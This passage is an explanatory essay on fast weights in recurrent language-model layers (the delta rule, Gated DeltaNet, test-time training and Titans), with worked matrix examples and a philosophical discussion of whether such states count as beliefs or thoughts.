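# Recurrent states as fast weights, and learning at inference time

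## Weights, activations and two kinds of belief

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Suppose a user gives one a long document whose first page contains the sentence "Anna has moved to Rome". Forty pages later, after a lot of text about other people, there is a question about which city Anna lives in, and the model answers "Rome". Where was that information while the model was processing page twenty, which doesn't mention Anna? The model didn't learn it in training, which ended before anyone wrote the document.

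Language models differ in how they store the text they have read. The most common design keeps a separate record of every word. Other designs compress the text into a fixed-size block of numbers. In one family of these, the block is a matrix or a small neural network, which the model rewrites at every word and also uses as one of its layers. Researchers call the numbers in such a block fast weights. Fast weights complicate attempts to describe a network in psychological terms. Some philosophers have placed a network's current thoughts in its activations and its standing beliefs in its weights, but fast weights could arguably count as both activations and weights.

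### What a network computes and what it keeps

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new vectors from the old ones. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) follow the words "The cat sat on the" through this process. At first, the vector for "sat" carries information about that word alone. After a layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, the vector may also encode that the cat was the subject. The model uses the last vector to compute a probability for every possible next token, including "mat".

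The weights are the numbers by which each layer multiplies its input vectors. Developers set them by training the model to predict the next token in a huge quantity of text. After each prediction, a procedure called gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved it. After training, the weights normally stay the same for every user and document. They are called slow weights because they change only in training. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, such as the successive vectors for "sat". A different sentence produces different activations from the same slow weights.

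Most activations are used for one token and then discarded, so they cannot hold Anna's new address for later tokens. Some layer has to carry information from token to token, and that information is the layer's recurrent state. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, divide a sequence model's variables into those that last for a single step, those that make up the state that serves as short-term memory, and parameters that training has fixed.

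Many layers fill and consult their state by means of three vectors, which they compute from each token with the help of slow weights. The key is the address to write to, the value is the content to write, and the query is the address to read from. In Anna's case a layer might produce a key that stands for Anna's place of residence and a value that stands for Rome, and the question forty pages on would produce a query that closely resembles the key. (Training shapes these vectors, and nothing obliges them to match labels as tidy as those.)

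The transformer, the standard architecture for language models, stores all its keys and values in a list called the key-value cache. At each new token, the layer compares the query with every key in the list, turns the similarities into proportions, and returns an average of the values weighted by those proportions. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes this cache as a hidden state too, another name for a recurrent state, but one that grows with the text. The work per token also grows, because the layer scans the whole list each time. So by page twenty, a transformer still has Anna's address as a separate item in the list, among thousands of others.

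### A state that serves as weights

The conventional recurrent neural network, an older type of network, carries a single vector instead. The vector's length stays the same however much text the network processes, so the work per token is constant, but all the useful information from earlier tokens has to fit into that vector.

Fast-weight models also have a state of fixed size, but they arrange it as a matrix, which lets it act as the weights of a layer. An ordinary layer multiplies an input vector by a weight matrix and passes on the result. A fast-weight model multiplies a query by its state in the same way, y = Wq, where q is the query, W the state and y the output. The output is a blend of stored values, weighted towards those whose keys most resemble the query. Training fixes W in an ordinary layer, but a fast-weight model updates W at every token it reads, by rules that range from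 plain addition to a full step of gradient descent.

Each write is spread across the whole matrix and added to the earlier ones, so no single entry holds Anna's address. Retrieving the address requires multiplying the whole matrix by a suitable query.

In *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016) explained that fast weights had seemed foreign to the field because neural network research had largely used only two types of variable: activities, which represent the current or recent input, and weights, which capture regularities across many inputs. They saw "no good reason for this restriction" and proposed a third type that changes more slowly than activities but much faster than ordinary weights. Part of the attraction was capacity, since a network with H units has H activities but H² possible connections among them. A network with 100 units therefore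 has 10,000 fast weights, which can store at most about 100 separate vectors of 100 numbers each.

One of their experiments is a small version of Anna's case. A network read a string of letters and digits such as c9k8j3f1, then saw one of the letters again and had to return the digit that had followed it. With 20 recurrent units, the network with fast weights was wrong 1.81 percent of the time, while a long short-term memory network, a common recurrent design whose state consists of vectors, was wrong 60.81 percent of the time. With 100 units, neither made any errors. On this task, then, vectors could do everything fast weights did if the network had enough units, but fast weights let a small network hold more.

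Irie and Gershman trace the idea to the 1980s, when von der Malsburg and, a few years later, Hinton and Plaut proposed connections with a slow and a fast component. In Hinton and Plaut's version, the two components differed only in their learning rate. In the early 1990s, Schmidhuber proposed having one network, the slow net, learn to produce the weight changes of another, the fast net. In most of the practical models that Irie and Gershman review, both nets are very small. The slow net consists of the slow weights that produce keys, values and queries, and the fast net is the state matrix that multiplies the query.

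Fast and slow weights are named for how often they change. Fast weights change at every token, while slow weights change from one training sequence to the next and usually stop changing after training. Irie and Gershman concede that the terms fit badly when a learning algorithm also changes the slow weights at every step, though such algorithms are uncommon in practice.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

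A model of this kind has two sets of weights and two processes that change them, which are easy to confuse. Sun and colleagues distinguish the processes as an inner and an outer loop. In their test-time training (TTT) layer, the recurrent state is itself a small model, and the inner loop updates it with a step of gradient descent at each token. The inner loop runs along the sequence whenever the network processes text, both in training and in use.

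The outer loop is ordinary training. The whole network predicts the next tokens of many sequences, and gradient descent adjusts the slow weights, including the matrices that produce keys, values and queries. Computing the gradients requires tracing each slow weight's effect through all the inner updates, which means taking gradients of gradients. The outer loop therefore determines what kind of information the inner loop will write and how later tokens will find it, but not the specific facts in a given sequence, such as where Anna lives.

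Whether the state W counts as a parameter depends on the loop. W is the only thing that changes in the inner loop, but in the outer loop, Sun and colleagues write, it is "merely a hidden state, not a parameter". Their sample code registers the matrices for keys, values and queries as trainable, but it creates a new inner model at the start of each sequence and updates that model separately as the tokens arrive. In the simplest version, the new model's weights all start at zero. This return to a starting value is the reset. After the reset, nothing about Anna remains, and the network that processes the next document is identical to the one that processed the first.

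A language model's slow weights are in effect a compressed form of an enormous body of text, and a user can get knowledge back out of them by questioning the model. Sun and colleagues wanted to compress the current document in the same way, so they applied training methods to the state, even though it is short-lived. The state can therefore be seen as a small body of knowledge about the text so far, although in the outer loop it is an intermediate result.

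### Judging and believing

Philosophers of mind distinguish standing beliefs from occurrent states, and the distinction bears on which of these descriptions is apt. A standing belief is one a person holds even when it is not active. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) gives the stock example that he believes Paris is the capital of France even while he is asleep. He calls this a dispositional belief. An occurrent state is active at the time, as when he judges that France has won more medals than Australia. Chalmers prefers to call this a judgment and keep the word "belief" for the standing kind.

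The same belief can be occurrent at one time and standing at another. The entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Eve, who believes that birds are cute. Her belief is occurrent when it is at the front of her mind, as it may be while she watches a sparrow take a dust bath, and standing the rest of the time. Standing beliefs also differ in how readily they come to mind, so a prompt that brings up one may not bring up another.

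The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives an example closer to Anna's case. Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and does not think about it for several days. Then, while watching a video about molluscs with their daughter, Kai remembers the fact and tells her. On the usual view, Kai believed it all along. A person who read about Anna's move and answered the question forty pages later would be in much the same position, over a shorter time.

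The distinction between occurrent and non-occurrent states is less firm than its popularity suggests. Bartlett (2018), in *Occurrent states*, complains that nobody had explained it in any real detail. Philosophers tend to presuppose either that occurrent states are the conscious ones, or that non-occurrent states are dispositions and occurrent states their manifestations. Bartlett finds both accounts inadequate and proposes that occurrent states are active states. The choice matters for machines because, if "occurrent" meant "conscious", we would have to decide whether a network is conscious before applying the word to it, whereas we can at least look for activity.

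Philosophers also disagree about what a standing belief is. Representationalists hold that believing something means having a mental representation of it that is available for reasoning and action. Dispositionalists hold that it means being disposed to speak and act as though the thing were true, and that internal structure matters only insofar as it produces those dispositions. (The term "dispositional belief" is another name for standing belief, and using it doesn't commit anyone to dispositionalism.) The question of which of a network's numbers hold a belief is primarily a representationalist one.

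### Beliefs in the weights, thoughts in the activations

Chalmers applies the distinction to neural networks in two parenthetical remarks, writing that activations would encode occurrent attitudes and weights would encode dispositional ones. An attitude is a state, such as belief or desire, that someone has toward a proposition. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly write in a footnote that a network would store dispositional representations in its weights, while occurrent ones would appear in its activations in response to prompts. Their main text describes activations as temporary and specific to a computation, and weights as a more permanent store of what the model has learned. Neither paper defends the mapping at length. Goldstein and Levinstein introduce it while answering an objection about whether a model with frozen weights can revise its beliefs.

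For ordinary transformers, the mapping has some experimental support. Chalmers describes work in which Meng and colleagues traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to a middle layer of a language model. When researchers retrained that layer, the model placed the tower in Rome and advised people who wanted to see it to fly there. The edit was fragile, since the model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower. Still, changing the weights had changed something that behaved a little like a standing belief.

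Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes, small classifiers given only the network's activations, identified whether a square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 percent. When the experimenters altered the activations that encoded a square, the network's predicted moves changed accordingly, which shows that the network used the current position encoded in its activations.

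Both papers use the word "belief" carefully. Chalmers allows for generalized attitudes that do not presuppose a mind, and on his account even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they call the evidence for full beliefs and desires inconclusive. Claims about what a matrix of fast weights "believes" need at least as much caution.

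When a fast-weight model is on page twenty of a document, the numbers that hold Anna's address are activations by origin, because the network computed them from this document, the outer loop never trained them, and the reset will erase them. By function they are weights. They multiply the vectors that pass through the layer, they hold many associations at once, and the one about Anna can contribute almost nothing until a matching query arrives. Under the mapping, the address is therefore an occurrent thought if classified by origin and a standing belief if classified by function. The mapping also fits a transformer's cache imperfectly, because the cache too keeps items that nothing is using, but its entries remain separate records of past activations.

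This leaves one question about a state and another about a process. While the model processes page twenty, is the information about Anna more like a judgment in progress or a stored belief? And when the model rewrote its matrix on page one, was it thinking (working through the material at hand) or learning (acquiring something it did not have before)?

Answering one question need not settle the other. A pocket calculator can keep a number in memory while its owner does other sums, so it stores the number, but few people would say it has learned it. In-context learning, in which a model uses information in its input to improve at a task while its slow weights stay unchanged, is an example of the opposite kind. Goldstein and Levinstein mention prompts that state the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi and then ask for Marie Curie's. Models often do better after such examples, and they take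 this as a sign that the model learns from them, although in a transformer the examples leave behind only activations.

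## The delta rule, a state that corrects its own errors

Whether a model learns when it rewrites its matrix may depend on the rule it uses. Under the simplest rule, the model adds each new association to the matrix, regardless of what the matrix already holds. Under the delta rule, the model first reads the matrix, compares the result with the new value, and writes only the difference. Widrow and Hoff published the delta rule in 1960 as a way to train ordinary weights, and researchers built it into the state of a language model about sixty years later. The idea of keeping a memory in fast-changing connections has a separate history that starts in brain theory.

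### From switching synapses to a network that programs another

Suppose you are looking at a red square and a blue circle. If your brain has cells for red, blue, square and circle, all four are active, and their activity alone doesn't show which colour goes with which shape. In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, von der Malsburg (1981) traced the difficulties of the conventional theory of the brain to its lack of a way to express relations between active cells, such as which ones represent parts of the same object. He proposed that synapses, the connections between cells, switch quickly between conducting and non-conducting states, depending on correlations in the timing of the cells' signals. The connections would then carry part of the information about the current scene.

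The idea of changeable connections already existed by then. Irie and Gershman point out that McCulloch and Pitts discussed "alterable synapses" in 1943, but proposed replacing them with loops of activity, which could simulate the same effect. So there was an early reason to doubt that we can conclude much about psychology just from a memory being stored in connections rather than in activity.

*Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (Hinton and Plaut, 1987) added each connection's fast weight to its slow one, whereas von der Malsburg's scheme in effect multiplied the two. This brought fast weights into networks trained by gradient descent. But the two sets of weights differed only in learning rate, so the network could not learn what to write into its fast weights or when.

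In 1991 and 1992, Schmidhuber described a slow net that changes the weights of a second, fast net. *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* presented this design as an alternative to recurrent networks, one that might save storage. But a slow net that produced a separate change for each of 10,000 fast weights at every step would be enormous. One of Schmidhuber's solutions was to have the slow net produce two vectors of 100 numbers each, and to multiply every number in one by every number in the other. This operation, the outer product, turns 200 outputs into 10,000 weight changes.

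Earlier associative memories also used outer products, but their designers chose the patterns to associate. Schmidhuber's slow net learns to generate its own patterns, which correspond to today's keys and values. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) calls them "self-invented".

Schlag and colleagues connected the old idea of fast weights to current language models. They showed that a transformer's attention layer without the softmax (the step that turns similarities into proportions) computes exactly what an additive fast-weight model computes. They then asked how much such a memory can hold and whether it can revise what it holds. They concluded that the additive rule was poor at revision and replaced it with the delta rule, in a model now called DeltaNet.

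### Adding and correcting

Let Wₜ₋₁ be the matrix before the current token and Wₜ the matrix after it, and let k and v be the token's key and value. The additive rule is

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vkᵀ

where vkᵀ is the outer product. Its entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of v times the j-th number of k. Irie and Gershman call this a Hebbian-like rule, after Hebb's proposal that a connection strengthens when the cells on both sides of it are active together. The delta rule is

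Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + b(v − Wₜ₋₁k)kᵀ

where b is a number that sets the size of the step. The product Wₜ₋₁k is what the matrix currently returns for the key, so the term in brackets is the gap between the value wanted and the value returned. If the gap is zero, the matrix stays as it is.

This is one step of gradient descent on a simple loss, a quantity that the step is meant to reduce. Take half the squared error between Wk and v:

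L(W) = ½‖v − Wk‖²

The loss adds up the squared gaps for each number in the output and halves the total. Now consider one entry of W, in row i and column j. Changing it affects only the i-th output, and does so in proportion to the j-th number of k. The derivative of L with respect to that entry is therefore −(v − Wk)ᵢkⱼ, where the factor ½ has cancelled the 2 that comes from differentiating a square. Arranging the derivatives for all the entries in a matrix gives the gradient, −(v − Wk)kᵀ. Gradient descent subtracts b times the gradient, evaluated at the old matrix:

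Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − b × [−(v − Wₜ₋₁k)kᵀ] = Wₜ₋₁ + b(v − Wₜ₋₁k)kᵀ

which is the delta rule. Widrow and Hoff derived it in essentially this way. They were adjusting weights during training, whereas DeltaNet takes the step at every token it processes.

A small example shows the difference between the two rules. Suppose keys and values have two numbers each, the matrix starts as all zeros, and b = 1. If we write the value (3, 1) at the key (1, 0), both rules give a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (1, 0). Multiplying this matrix by the key returns the original value, (3, 1).

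We now write the value (0, 2) at the same key. The additive rule adds the new value to the old one, so its matrix has rows (3, 0) and (3, 0). Reading the key returns (3, 3), which is neither of the values we wrote. The delta rule first reads the key, which returns (3, 1), and computes the gap (0, 2) − (3, 1) = (−3, 1). Adding this gap at the key gives rows (0, 0) and (2, 0), and reading the key now returns (0, 2).

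Anna's case works the same way. If she is in Rome on page one of the document and moves to Lisbon on page ten, a model might well produce nearly the same key both times. An additive matrix would then return the sum of the values for Rome and Lisbon, while a delta-rule matrix could return Lisbon. The additive rule also goes wrong when nothing has changed. If the document mentions Rome twice, the additive matrix returns twice the value for Rome, as Irie and Gershman show with a similar example. The delta rule writes nothing the second time because the stored value already matches the new one.

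### How much to write and how much to keep

Setting b = 1 by hand keeps the example simple, but DeltaNet computes a new b for every token. A trained vector of slow weights multiplies the token's vector, and a squashing function turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. To see what that number does, multiply the new matrix by the key that has just been used. When the key has length 1, the result is

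Wₜk = (1 − b)Wₜ₋₁k + bv

so b is the proportion of the old value that the new one replaces. With b = 0.5, the second write in the example would have left (1.5, 1.5) at the key, and with b = 0 it would have had no effect. (The key needs to have length 1 because its squared length multiplies the step, so that a longer key would make b = 1 overshoot. Later versions rescale their keys for this sort of reason.)

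Training can therefore teach the model to write strongly at an informative word such as "Rome" and very little at "has". Schlag and colleagues note that b depends directly only on the current token's vector, but in every layer after the first, that vector also carries information about the context. The same word can get a large step in one sentence and a small one in another.

The delta rule edits one association at a time, which is a disadvantage when a whole subject has become irrelevant. If the document ends its story about Anna and turns to the tax code, the model would have to overwrite the old associations key by key. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, added a forgetting factor for such cases. Their Gated DeltaNet multiplies the whole matrix by a number a, between 0 and 1, before it applies the delta rule:

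Wₜ = aWₜ₋₁ + b(v − aWₜ₋₁k)kᵀ

The model computes both a and b from each token. When a is close to 1, the rule is nearly the plain delta rule, and when a is close to 0, it erases almost everything in the matrix and writes the current pair into it. Values in between shrink everything in the matrix by the same factor. With a constant factor of 0.99, about 37 percent of a stored value remains after 100 tokens if no later write refreshes it.

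Mamba2, a widely used recurrent model, has a forgetting factor of this kind but otherwise only adds associations, so it can't fade one without fading all the others by the same proportion. The delta rule can erase a single association by writing a value of zero at its key. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the two mechanisms as complementary, because forgetting clears the memory quickly and the delta rule makes precise changes. In their tests on trained models, the combination mostly did better than either alone.

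In training terms, the forgetting factor is weight decay, a standard technique that pulls weights towards zero to stop them from growing too large. It is less clear that the term fits a state, because weight decay in training discourages a network from fitting its data too closely, whereas the forgetting factor in Gated DeltaNet mainly clears old information so the state can store new information.

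### When keys overlap

The matrix needs room because associations interfere with one another. After the second write in the example, the delta-rule matrix has rows (0, 0) and (2, 0), and the key (1, 0) returns (0, 2). A third write stores the value (1, 1) at a different key, (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1. The matrix already returns (0, 1.2) for this key, so the gap is (1, 1) − (0, 1.2) = (1, −0.2). Adding this gap at the key gives a matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (1.88, −0.16).

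The new key now returns (1, 1) exactly, but the second write has also changed what the old key (1, 0) returns. It should still return (0, 2), but it now returns (0.6, 1.88). This error is the gap times the overlap between the keys, and the overlap here is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. If the new key had been (0, 1), at right angles to the old one, the overlap would have been zero and the old key would still return (0, 2).

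Schlag and colleagues derive the capacity limit from this. Associations don't interfere only if their keys are orthogonal (at right angles to each other), and a space of d dimensions has room for only d orthogonal directions. In the two-dimensional example, once values are stored at (1, 0) and (0, 1), every other key is a mixture of those two keys, and the matrix returns the same mixture of their values. For (0.6, 0.8) it must return 0.6 times the first value plus 0.8 times the second, so no update rule can store an independent third value there.

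This is why a 100-by-100 matrix is limited to about 100 vectors, while a forty-page document has many thousands of tokens. Real models have several such matrices in each layer, and they don't have to write every token. A matrix also doesn't fail suddenly at the 101st association, because keys that overlap only slightly cause only slight errors. But once a model has to store more associations in a matrix than the matrix has dimensions, some of the readings will be mixtures, which Yang and colleagues call "memory collisions".

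Some of the damage in the example was avoidable, though. Two associations fit in a two-dimensional matrix even when their keys overlap, and the matrix with rows (0, 1.25) and (2, −0.25) returns both values exactly. The delta rule did not find it because each step uses only the current pair. Alternating between the two pairs many times would gradually bring the matrix closer to that solution, as repeated passes through the data do in ordinary training, but a model processes each token in a document only once.

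Yang and colleagues mention an alternative, the Mesa layer, which minimises the error over the entire history of pairs. This may not be better for a text in which facts change. In the example, the history includes the values (3, 1) and (0, 2), both at the key (1, 0), and the matrix with the least total error would return their average, (1.5, 1.5). Averaging makes sense when the two values are noisy measurements of the same thing, but here (3, 1) is outdated because Anna has moved from Rome to Lisbon.

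Interference can also be useful. The matrix returned (0, 1.2) for the key (0.6, 0.8) before anything had been written under that key, because the key resembles (1, 0). A dictionary returns nothing for a word it doesn't contain, but a matrix answers every query on the basis of similar keys. If training has given similar keys to similar subjects, that answer may be a good guess. The same overlaps that corrupt old associations therefore let the matrix generalise from stored cases to new ones, which is a large part of what people expect of learning.

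### Writing every update as a loss

Because the delta rule can be derived from a squared error, one could say that the model is training a small network as it reads. Many other recurrent models can be treated the same way. Irie and Gershman list ten update rules and give each a local loss, which is defined for the current token alone. One gradient step on that loss produces the update. The table shows six of the ten, in the notation used above.

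| Model | New matrix | Local loss |
|---|---|---|
| Additive rule | Wₜ₋₁ + vkᵀ | −vᵀWk |
| DeltaNet | Wₜ₋₁ + b(v − Wₜ₋₁k)kᵀ | ½‖v − Wk‖² |
| OjaNet | Wₜ₋₁ + bv(k − Wₜ₋₁ᵀv)ᵀ | −vᵀWk + ½‖Wᵀv‖² |
| RetNet (a fixed) and Mamba2 (a computed per token) | aWₜ₋₁ + vkᵀ | −vᵀWk + ½(1 − a)‖W‖² |
| Gated DeltaNet | aWₜ₋₁ + b(v − aWₜ₋₁k)kᵀ | (1/2a)‖v − aWk‖² + ((1 − a)/2b)‖W‖² |

The additive rule's loss is −vᵀWk, the negative of a similarity score between v and the reading Wk. This loss has no minimum, because making the matrix larger in the right direction always lowers it, and the rule makes the same update even when the matrix already returns the right value. Multiplying out DeltaNet's loss gives ½‖v‖² − vᵀWk + ½‖Wk‖². Apart from a constant, this is the additive loss plus a penalty on large readings, and the penalty makes the delta rule stop updating the matrix once Wk equals v.

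Adding the constant ½‖k‖² to OjaNet's loss gives ½‖k − Wᵀv‖², which is half the squared error in recovering the key from the value, so OjaNet in effect applies the delta rule with the roles of key and value swapped.

The table is useful for comparing models whose names don't show how they are related. It is weak evidence that these models learn at inference time, because such losses are too easy to find, and more than one can fit the same update. Yang and colleagues' own table pairs the DeltaNet update with a different objective, which penalises any change to the matrix and rewards agreement with the correction b(v − Wₜ₋₁k). The update minimises this objective exactly. For Irie and Gershman, the same update is a single step towards the minimum of a squared error, and usually stops short of it. Both derivations are correct, and the matrix changes in the same way under either.

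Any update can be written as minimising some loss. Let W be the state and N its new value, however the model computed it. The loss ½‖W − N‖² is smallest when W equals N, and one gradient step of size 1 takes W to N. If this were enough for learning, every device with a memory would learn, including a pocket calculator. Storing the number 7 in the calculator's memory changes the old contents w to w + (7 − w) = 7, which is the delta rule with a key of 1 and b = 1.

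A stricter test might be whether the update depends on what the state already contains. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) distinguishes the two rules this way, since DeltaNet takes the previous fast weights into account when it generates an update and the additive model does not. This difference produces the (3, 3) in the example. But the calculator passes this test too, because storing 7 when its memory already holds 7 changes nothing. Its memory has no overlapping keys, so it lacks the delta rule's ability to change what is retrieved for other keys by writing to one. If the delta rule has a better claim to be learning than the calculator does, the reason is probably generalisation more than the loss.

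The update can also have the form of a training step without reducing the error. Irie and Gershman report that DeltaNet now usually allows b to range up to 2. For a key of length 1 and b = 2, the new reading is 2v − Wₜ₋₁k, which is as far from v as the old reading was, but on the opposite side. If v is zero, the reading changes sign.

To track parity, meaning whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, a model needs to be able to change the sign of a stored value. It can store a 1 at some key, flip the sign at every one in the string, and set b to 0 at every zero. A negative value at the end means that the number of ones was odd. Irie and Gershman note that DeltaNet models can handle such tasks, while models that only fade their old contents and add new contents fail at them. The formula is still the delta rule, but here it carries out a computation on the string, and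 it would be odd to describe each flip as correcting a mistake.

### An error measured against the model's own target

In the delta rule, the target is v, which the model computes with its slow weights, as it does the key and the step size. The "error" v − Wk is therefore the difference between two quantities inside the model, its encoding of the current token and what it reads from memory. In ordinary training, the target comes from outside the network, because it is the actual next word in the text.

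A low inner error means that the matrix returns what the model was writing to it, whether or not that was worth storing. If the document is wrong and Anna never moved to Rome, the delta rule will still store Rome and bring the error to zero. A person who trusted the document would be misled too. But the error can also vanish when the model has got nothing useful out of the text. If the slow weights are random, the keys and values are meaningless, yet with keys of length 1 and b = 1, each write still brings the error for the current pair to zero, as it would in a trained model.

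The outside world influences v partly through the outer loop, which adjusted the slow weights until the values they produce were useful for predicting real text. This connects the inner error to the world, but the connection was fixed before the model processed the current document.

Error feedback can also come through the input. Irie and Gershman argue that for any sequence model to learn a new task from observations, its input has to include error feedback, such as the correct answer to the previous question. Ordinary text provides this because each new token shows the model the correct answer to its last prediction. But the delta rule doesn't compare the prediction with the token, so the feedback can affect the matrix only if the slow weights incorporate it into v (or into k and b).

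The slow weights can make a model learn from real errors even when its update rule contains no error term. Irie and Gershman describe a construction by von Oswald and colleagues in which a model receives examples of an unknown function, each with its correct output. The slow weights set v to the difference between a starting guess and the correct output. The plain additive rule then accumulates the weight change that one step of gradient descent on those examples would make, up to a sign that a later layer can reverse. A DeltaNet's rule does contain an error term, but if its values are badly chosen, it can spend a whole document correcting errors that have no bearing on anything outside the model.

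## Test-time training, Titans and states that are whole networks

The delta rule takes one gradient step on a squared error to update a single matrix, but gradient descent can train any network whose output changes smoothly with its weights. The designer of a trainable state must therefore choose what to train, which error to reduce and how often to update the weights. Researchers have tried small networks as states, and then parts of the language model itself. Some have also replaced the model's own target with the next word of the text.

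### One token through a TTT layer

Sun and colleagues wanted to compress a document into the state in the way that training compresses text into slow weights, so they made the state a small model f with weights W, and made the update a training step. At each token, the layer computes a key k, a value v and a query q from the token's vector x, and measures how badly f maps the key to the value:

ℓ(W; x) = ‖f(k; W) − v‖²

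It then takes one gradient step of size b and passes the query through the updated model:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − b∇ℓ(Wₜ₋₁; xₜ)

yₜ = f(qₜ; Wₜ)

Because the query comes after the update, the output at a token already reflects what the layer has just written.

The simplest version of the method, which had no keys or values, corrupted the token's vector and trained f to restore the original, a standard way to learn from unlabelled data. In the final version, the key serves as the corrupted copy, since it holds fewer numbers than the full vector. The value replaces the original as the training target because not everything in a token's vector is worth storing.

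Sun and colleagues plotted this loss for the first three TTT layers of a small network, over sequences of 2,048 tokens. One step lowered the loss on the current token but never to zero. As the sequence went on, the loss after the step also fell further below what the starting weights would have given. So the updates on earlier tokens seem to have helped the layer fit later ones, although text is so repetitive that simply storing earlier tokens might explain part of this.

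When f only multiplies the key by a matrix, the update is the delta rule. TTT-Linear, the simpler of the two layers Sun and colleagues built, extends this rule by rescaling the matrix's output and adding the input back in, which keeps training stable, and by computing gradients in batches of 16 tokens. All 16 gradients use the weights from the end of the previous batch, so the hardware can compute them in parallel.

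Batching can keep the delta rule from replacing an old value when the new one arrives in the same batch. Suppose the document gives Anna's addresses in Rome and Lisbon within one batch, as the values (3, 1) and (0, 2) at the key (1, 0), and the matrix starts at zero. With b = 1 and plain delta-rule updates, the layer computes both gaps against zero, so it adds both values in full. The key then returns (3, 3), the same useless sum that the additive rule gives. Sun and colleagues proved more generally that if the batch is the whole sequence and a linear f starts at zero, the layer computes exactly what attention without the softmax computes. Of all the changes they made to that baseline, cutting the batch from 2,048 tokens to 16 helped most.

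They also proved that ordinary attention fits their scheme when f is a method that keeps every example and averages the values whose keys resemble the query. Such a method has no weights, and "training" it means adding an item to a list. This generality is useful for designing layers, but since the term "test-time training" also covers a transformer's cache, applying it to a layer isn't evidence that the layer does more than keep records.

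### A state with two layers

In TTT-MLP, the second layer Sun and colleagues built, f is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the kind of small network that also sits in every block of a transformer. Leaving out the rescaling, it computes

f(k; W) = W₂σ(W₁k)

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices and σ is a smooth function that largely passes positive numbers and suppresses negative ones. The middle layer is four times as wide as the input. For keys of 64 numbers, TTT-Linear has 4,096 fast weights and TTT-MLP has 32,768, not counting a few extras.

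A network with a middle layer differs from a single matrix in more than size. Once a matrix stores values at the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), its output at (0.6, 0.8) is fixed. In a network, a middle unit can add the two numbers in the key, subtract 1, and output the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. This unit outputs 0 for the first two keys and 0.4 for the third, so the second matrix can use it to add any correction to the third reading without changing the first two.

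Whether one gradient step per token will find such a unit is another matter. Let e = f(k; W) − v be the error and h = σ(W₁k) the output of the middle layer. Apart from a factor of 2, the gradients are

for W₂: ehᵀ

for W₁: [(W₂ᵀe) ⊙ σ′(W₁k)]kᵀ

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number and σ′ is the slope of σ. The change to W₂ has the familiar form of the delta rule, with the middle layer's output in place of the key. The change to W₁ also depends on W₂, because the error has to travel back through W₂ to reach it. So the same token with the same error can leave quite different traces, depending on what the network has already stored.

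These formulas also show that a two-layer state can't start at zero. If W₁ and W₂ are both zero, then h and W₂ᵀe are zero, both gradients vanish, and the state stays at zero however long the text is. A matrix updated by the delta rule can learn from zero, but a network needs useful starting weights, which have to come from the outer loop.

### What training prepares

In Sun and colleagues' layers, the outer loop learns the starting weights W₀, which are the same for every sequence. Learning W₀ alone made the linear layer's predictions very slightly worse, but without it the layer would not train stably with the improvements they added afterwards.

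The outer loop also learns the three matrices that produce keys, values and queries, along with a vector that sets the step size for each token, as in DeltaNet. The step size is at most 1 for TTT-Linear and 0.1 for TTT-MLP.

In the outer loop, each training example is a whole sequence, and the training set is a collection of books or web pages. In the inner loop, each example is a token, and the training set is the document the model is processing. Sun and colleagues interpret the outer loop as choosing the inner loop's reconstruction task from a large family, based on whether training on that task makes the next word easier to predict.

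### Surprise and momentum in Titans

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, used the same squared error and also made the state a network of one or more layers. They changed the optimiser. In the notation used so far, their rule is

Sₜ = mSₜ₋₁ − b∇ℓ(Wₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Wₜ = aWₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

The model computes a, b and m from each token. The factor a is a forgetting gate like the one in Gated DeltaNet. The new element is S, a momentum term that accumulates recent gradients.

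Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise". They cite evidence that people remember events better when the events violate their expectations, and they reason that a large gradient marks an input unlike the earlier ones. When the memory is a matrix and the key has length 1, the size of the gradient is proportional to the distance between v and the value the memory returns. A word like "the" can therefore be very surprising in this sense if the memory returns the wrong value for it, even when the language model as a whole predicted the word easily.

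Behrouz and colleagues add momentum because they worry that gradients may become tiny after a few very surprising steps, causing the memory to miss important information that follows. They point out that a person may be surprised only for a moment, but that moment holds the person's attention and makes the whole episode memorable.

A small calculation suggests that the equations capture only some of this. Suppose the memory is a matrix that returns zero for Anna's key, with b = 0.5, m = 0.5 and no forgetting. Take the gradient of half the squared error, as for the delta rule, and assume that the tokens after "Rome" produce no gradients of their own. The reading for Anna's key is then 0.5v, 0.75v and 0.875v after the first three updates, and it approaches v. The memory keeps writing Anna's address for several tokens after the sentence ends, but it writes nothing about those tokens, because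 S contains only the old gradient. Anything else in the episode has to enter the memory through its own gradients. Momentum therefore prolongs the writing of the surprising item, but it's not clear that it does much to store the surroundings.

This means the recurrent state now has two parts, S and W. For a few tokens, some of Anna's address is in S and has not yet been added to W. The model can also set m close to 0 when the subject changes, which stops the old surprise from carrying over into the new context.

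### Short-term, long-term and persistent memory

Besides using the psychological term "surprise", *Titans* follows neuropsychology in defining memory as "a neural update caused by an input" and learning as the process of acquiring effective and useful memory. It also cites the view that human memory is a confederation of systems that can each operate independently, and accordingly gives its architecture three kinds of memory.

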